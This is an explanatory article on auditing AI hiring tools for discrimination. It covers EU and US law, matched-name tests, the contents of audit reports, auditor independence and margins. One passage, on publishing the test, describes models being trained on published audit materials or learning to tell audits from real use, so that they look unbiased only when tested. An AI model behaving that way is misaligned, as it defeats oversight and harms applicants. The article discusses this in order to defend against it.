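The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. The text adopted in 2024 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also design the system so that a person can understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, and override it. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act sets no threshold for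 the impact ratio and does not require matched-application tests.

These duties don't apply to hiring tools yet. The EU had planned to apply them from August 2, 2026, but postponed them to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which could help auditors who don't know applicants' race. Meanwhile, Europe's existing discrimination laws still apply.

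California also applies its existing discrimination law to automated hiring decisions, through Civil Rights Council regulations in effect since October 1, 2025. The regulations require employers to keep the related records for four years. They do not require an audit, but a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well it did so and how it responded to the results. In July 2026, lawmakers were considering further requirements for testing and transparency, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

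No US federal law requires a bias audit. Title VII still prohibits disparate impact, and private plaintiffs can still sue, but the government has largely stopped enforcing that part of the law. An April 2025 executive order rejected disparate-impact liability. According to a letter from Representative Bobby Scott, the EEOC announced that September that it would stop investigating such complaints.

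The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would also make these cases harder to win. According to the department's summary, an employer would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. Since 1991, Title VII has set a higher standard, requiring an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The opinion does not bind the courts, which will decide what employers have to prove.

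State law may therefore matter more. JD Supra describes an amendment to New York State's human rights law that covers disparate impact and applies a similar business necessity test.

### Which evidence supports which claim

None of these laws specifies the evidence for every claim that an employer, vendor or applicant might make.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
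|---|---|---|
| The tool treated this applicant differently | Repeated runs of the same application under many names | One name swap |
| This model favors a group when given this prompt | A preregistered paired audit with many names and adverts | An audit of another model or prompt |
| This tool has a disparate impact | Outcome records for each position | One ratio for all positions combined |
| Any gap is smaller than a stated size | An equivalence test, checked with planted disparities | A result that is not significant |
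| The practice is unlawful | Proof of the further legal elements, such as intent or a lack of job-relatedness | An impact ratio below 0.8 |

To show that a tool treated one applicant differently, an investigator needs the original application, the instruction and the same version of the model. They then run the application under many names. Suppose the tool always gives the same answer to the same text, and advances an application under 18 of 20 White names but only 9 of 20 Black names. If race made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.6% of the time. Repeating the test with the same names would add nothing, because the answers would be the same. If the answers vary from run to run, the investigator can compare how often each name advances. The investigator should also explain how they chose the case, because a 0.6% result is not surprising if it is the most uneven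 split among 10,000 applications.

A claim that a model favors one group requires an audit of many applications. An auditor preregisters an audit by publishing the main comparison and the planned analysis before collecting data. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or model that gives the most favorable result. Preregistration makes this easier to detect because readers can compare the final analysis with the plan.

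Vohra and Ravikiran argue that finding no bias with one form of question doesn't show that a model is unbiased on the other forms an employer might use. They recommend testing several forms, planting a known disparity and checking that the applications are equally strong across groups.

An audit for disparate impact should use the employer's actual cutoff and report each position separately. An auditor who includes similar positions or covers a longer period to get enough applicants should explain why.

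A vendor who claims that a tool has no meaningful gap should publish in advance how large a gap would count as meaningful, and show that the audit can detect a planted disparity no larger than that.

None of these tests can prove on its own that a practice is unlawful, because US courts also consider intent, job-relatedness or less discriminatory alternatives, depending on the claim. An auditor can help find such alternatives. Suppose a tool's current instruction gives an impact ratio of 0.72, while an instruction that lists the required skills gives 0.91. If the people selected under each instruction do equally good work, the second is a less discriminatory alternative. Applicants can rarely make this comparison, because they can't test the tool or see how well the people it selects do the job.

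### What an audit report should include

Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they collected, or the date the employer first used the tool in 86%. An audit report should include:

- the exact version of the model, and of the vendor's product if the model is part of one
- the full instruction, the job adverts and any details about the employer
- the temperature, whether the model reasoned before answering, and how often its answer changed when it received an identical application twice
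- every name or other signal, with evidence that people or models associate it with the intended group
- each form of answer tested, the cutoff and the share of applications advanced
- the number of pairs and discordant pairs, the confidence interval, and the smallest gap the test had an 80% chance of detecting
- the number of comparisons, including any left out of the main results, and the correction for multiple tests
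- for outcome records, the dates, the positions, the employers who supplied data, and the number and selection rate of applicants whose race or sex is unknown
- the raw outputs, with real applicants' personal details removed
- who paid for the audit, who set the margin and when
- the date on which the audit expires

Under New York City's rule, an audit is valid for one year, and the rule does not separately require a new one when a vendor changes the model. It would be better for an audit to expire after one year or when the model, instruction or cutoff next changes, whichever comes first. Vendors may object that they update their products too often for this, and a full audit after every small change would be excessive. The auditor could instead run a fixed set of applications through the old and new versions and repeat the full audit if the decisions differ noticeably.

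Employers should also keep old reports online. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results. They recommend that a public agency keep all audits in one place and in a format that software can read.

### Disputes over audit standards

Small employers may worry about the cost of an audit, most of which comes from designing the test and getting access to the tool. The requests themselves cost little. If each application takes 3,000 tokens and the model costs $2 per million tokens, 10,000 requests cost $60. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, say that writing matched résumés by hand for every update is too expensive, and propose having language models write them.

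Local Law 144 lets employers share the cost of an audit. An employer can rely on an audit of other employers' records if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. But the shared audit may contain very little of that employer's data, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much. It would be fairer for the vendor to pay for the main audit of a product and for each employer to check its own instruction and cutoff.

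Auditors may also have reason to please their clients. New York City's rule disqualifies anyone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either, but the employer can still choose and pay the auditor. One commenter on the city's draft rule warned that auditors could favor large clients, and argued that the city should regulate them as auditors in other industries are regulated. Three firms produced 56% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The commenter's concern has some support, because one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

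Licensing auditors could help, as could having a regulator assign them. Under either system, publishing the raw outputs would be useful because other researchers could check the calculations. But they couldn't tell from the outputs whether the auditor had tested the right version of the tool or chosen favorable applications.

Vendors often resist giving auditors more access because they want to protect trade secrets and applicants' privacy. An auditor can run a matched-application test without seeing the model's internal workings or real applicants' files, as long as they can submit fictitious applications to the complete product. Finding the cause of a gap in results may require more access. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they choose through the vendor's servers without seeing or copying the model itself. Local Law 144 doesn't guarantee auditors any particular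 level of access.

Publishing the test creates a different problem if developers can train on it. A model could learn to treat the published names and résumés equally without changing how it treats anyone else. The auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the method at the start but withholding the applications until the audit expires. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the files in advance would let readers confirm later that nobody had altered them. Using new names and résumés for each audit would also help. Vohra and Ravikiran also warn that developers should not use their questions about a request's purpose to train models to tell audits from real use.

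A demanding standard of proof can delay action while a tool continues to harm applicants. If a regulator waited for a preregistered audit before acting, a vendor could benefit by withholding access. The evidence required should depend on the consequences of a mistake. A suspicious result from 80 applicants is too weak to accuse an employer of breaking the law. It is still a good reason to stop automatic rejections and have people read the applications while someone runs a larger test, because this precaution is inexpensive and easy to reverse.

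Yashwant and colleagues' system labels each result "pass", "investigate" or "fail". In their example, one of the "investigate" results concerned the neutral résumés, which carried no demographic signal. Auditors should therefore treat "investigate" as a reason to collect more data, not as a finding of mild bias.

The hardest dispute may be over the margin, because there is no purely statistical way to decide how much discrimination is negligible. Vendors will prefer a wide margin, which is easier to satisfy, and applicants will prefer a narrow one. The four-fifths rule would be a very generous choice. A tool that advances 50% of one group could advance 40% of the other and still pass. With 500,000 applications from each group, 50,000 fewer would advance from the second group.

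A regulator could instead set the margin by the number of people affected. If it allowed at most 1,000 lost opportunities among the same million applications, the margin would be 0.2 percentage points. At GPT-3.5's rate of discordant pairs, an auditor would need about 124,000 pairs to rule out a gap of that size, compared with about 5,000 for a margin of 1 point. An audit that large may be reasonable for a vendor with hundreds of large customers but not for a shop that hires ten people a year.

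Yashwant and colleagues report each result against both a strict research threshold and a looser one meant for executives and lawyers. Although they label the two clearly, a company could still quote only the verdict under the looser threshold. When the law requires an audit, the regulator should set the threshold after hearing from vendors and applicants. In a voluntary audit, the employer can choose the threshold but should explain the choice and publish the full interval so readers can apply their own.

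### What a single operator can do

An operator can rarely detect a small gap from its own experience, but it can keep the evidence others would need. For each application, it should save the text and instruction the model received, the model version, the output, the recruiter's decision and the position. Without the original text and version, nobody can rerun a disputed decision. The operator should store any data on race or sex separately from the files recruiters see.

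If a recruiter notices something odd, such as an answer that changed when the applicant's name was swapped, the report to the vendor should include how many other swaps the recruiter tried and their results. The vendor can then look for the same pattern among its other customers.

Most operators will also need to combine their data with other operators' data. NYU Langone Health told New York City that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one fiscal year, an average of about 29 per position. Even a large hospital system would therefore have too few applicants to test most positions reliably on their own. It could combine similar jobs, or ask the vendor to pool records from several hospitals and report results for nurses and office staff separately.

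Before relying on a vendor's audit, an operator should ask whether it covered the current version of the tool, whether it used the same kinds of instructions and jobs as the operator uses, and how many applicants had no recorded race or sex. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the operator can commission a test of its own configuration that runs fictitious applications through the complete tool. It should decide beforehand what result would lead it to change the tool or stop using it.
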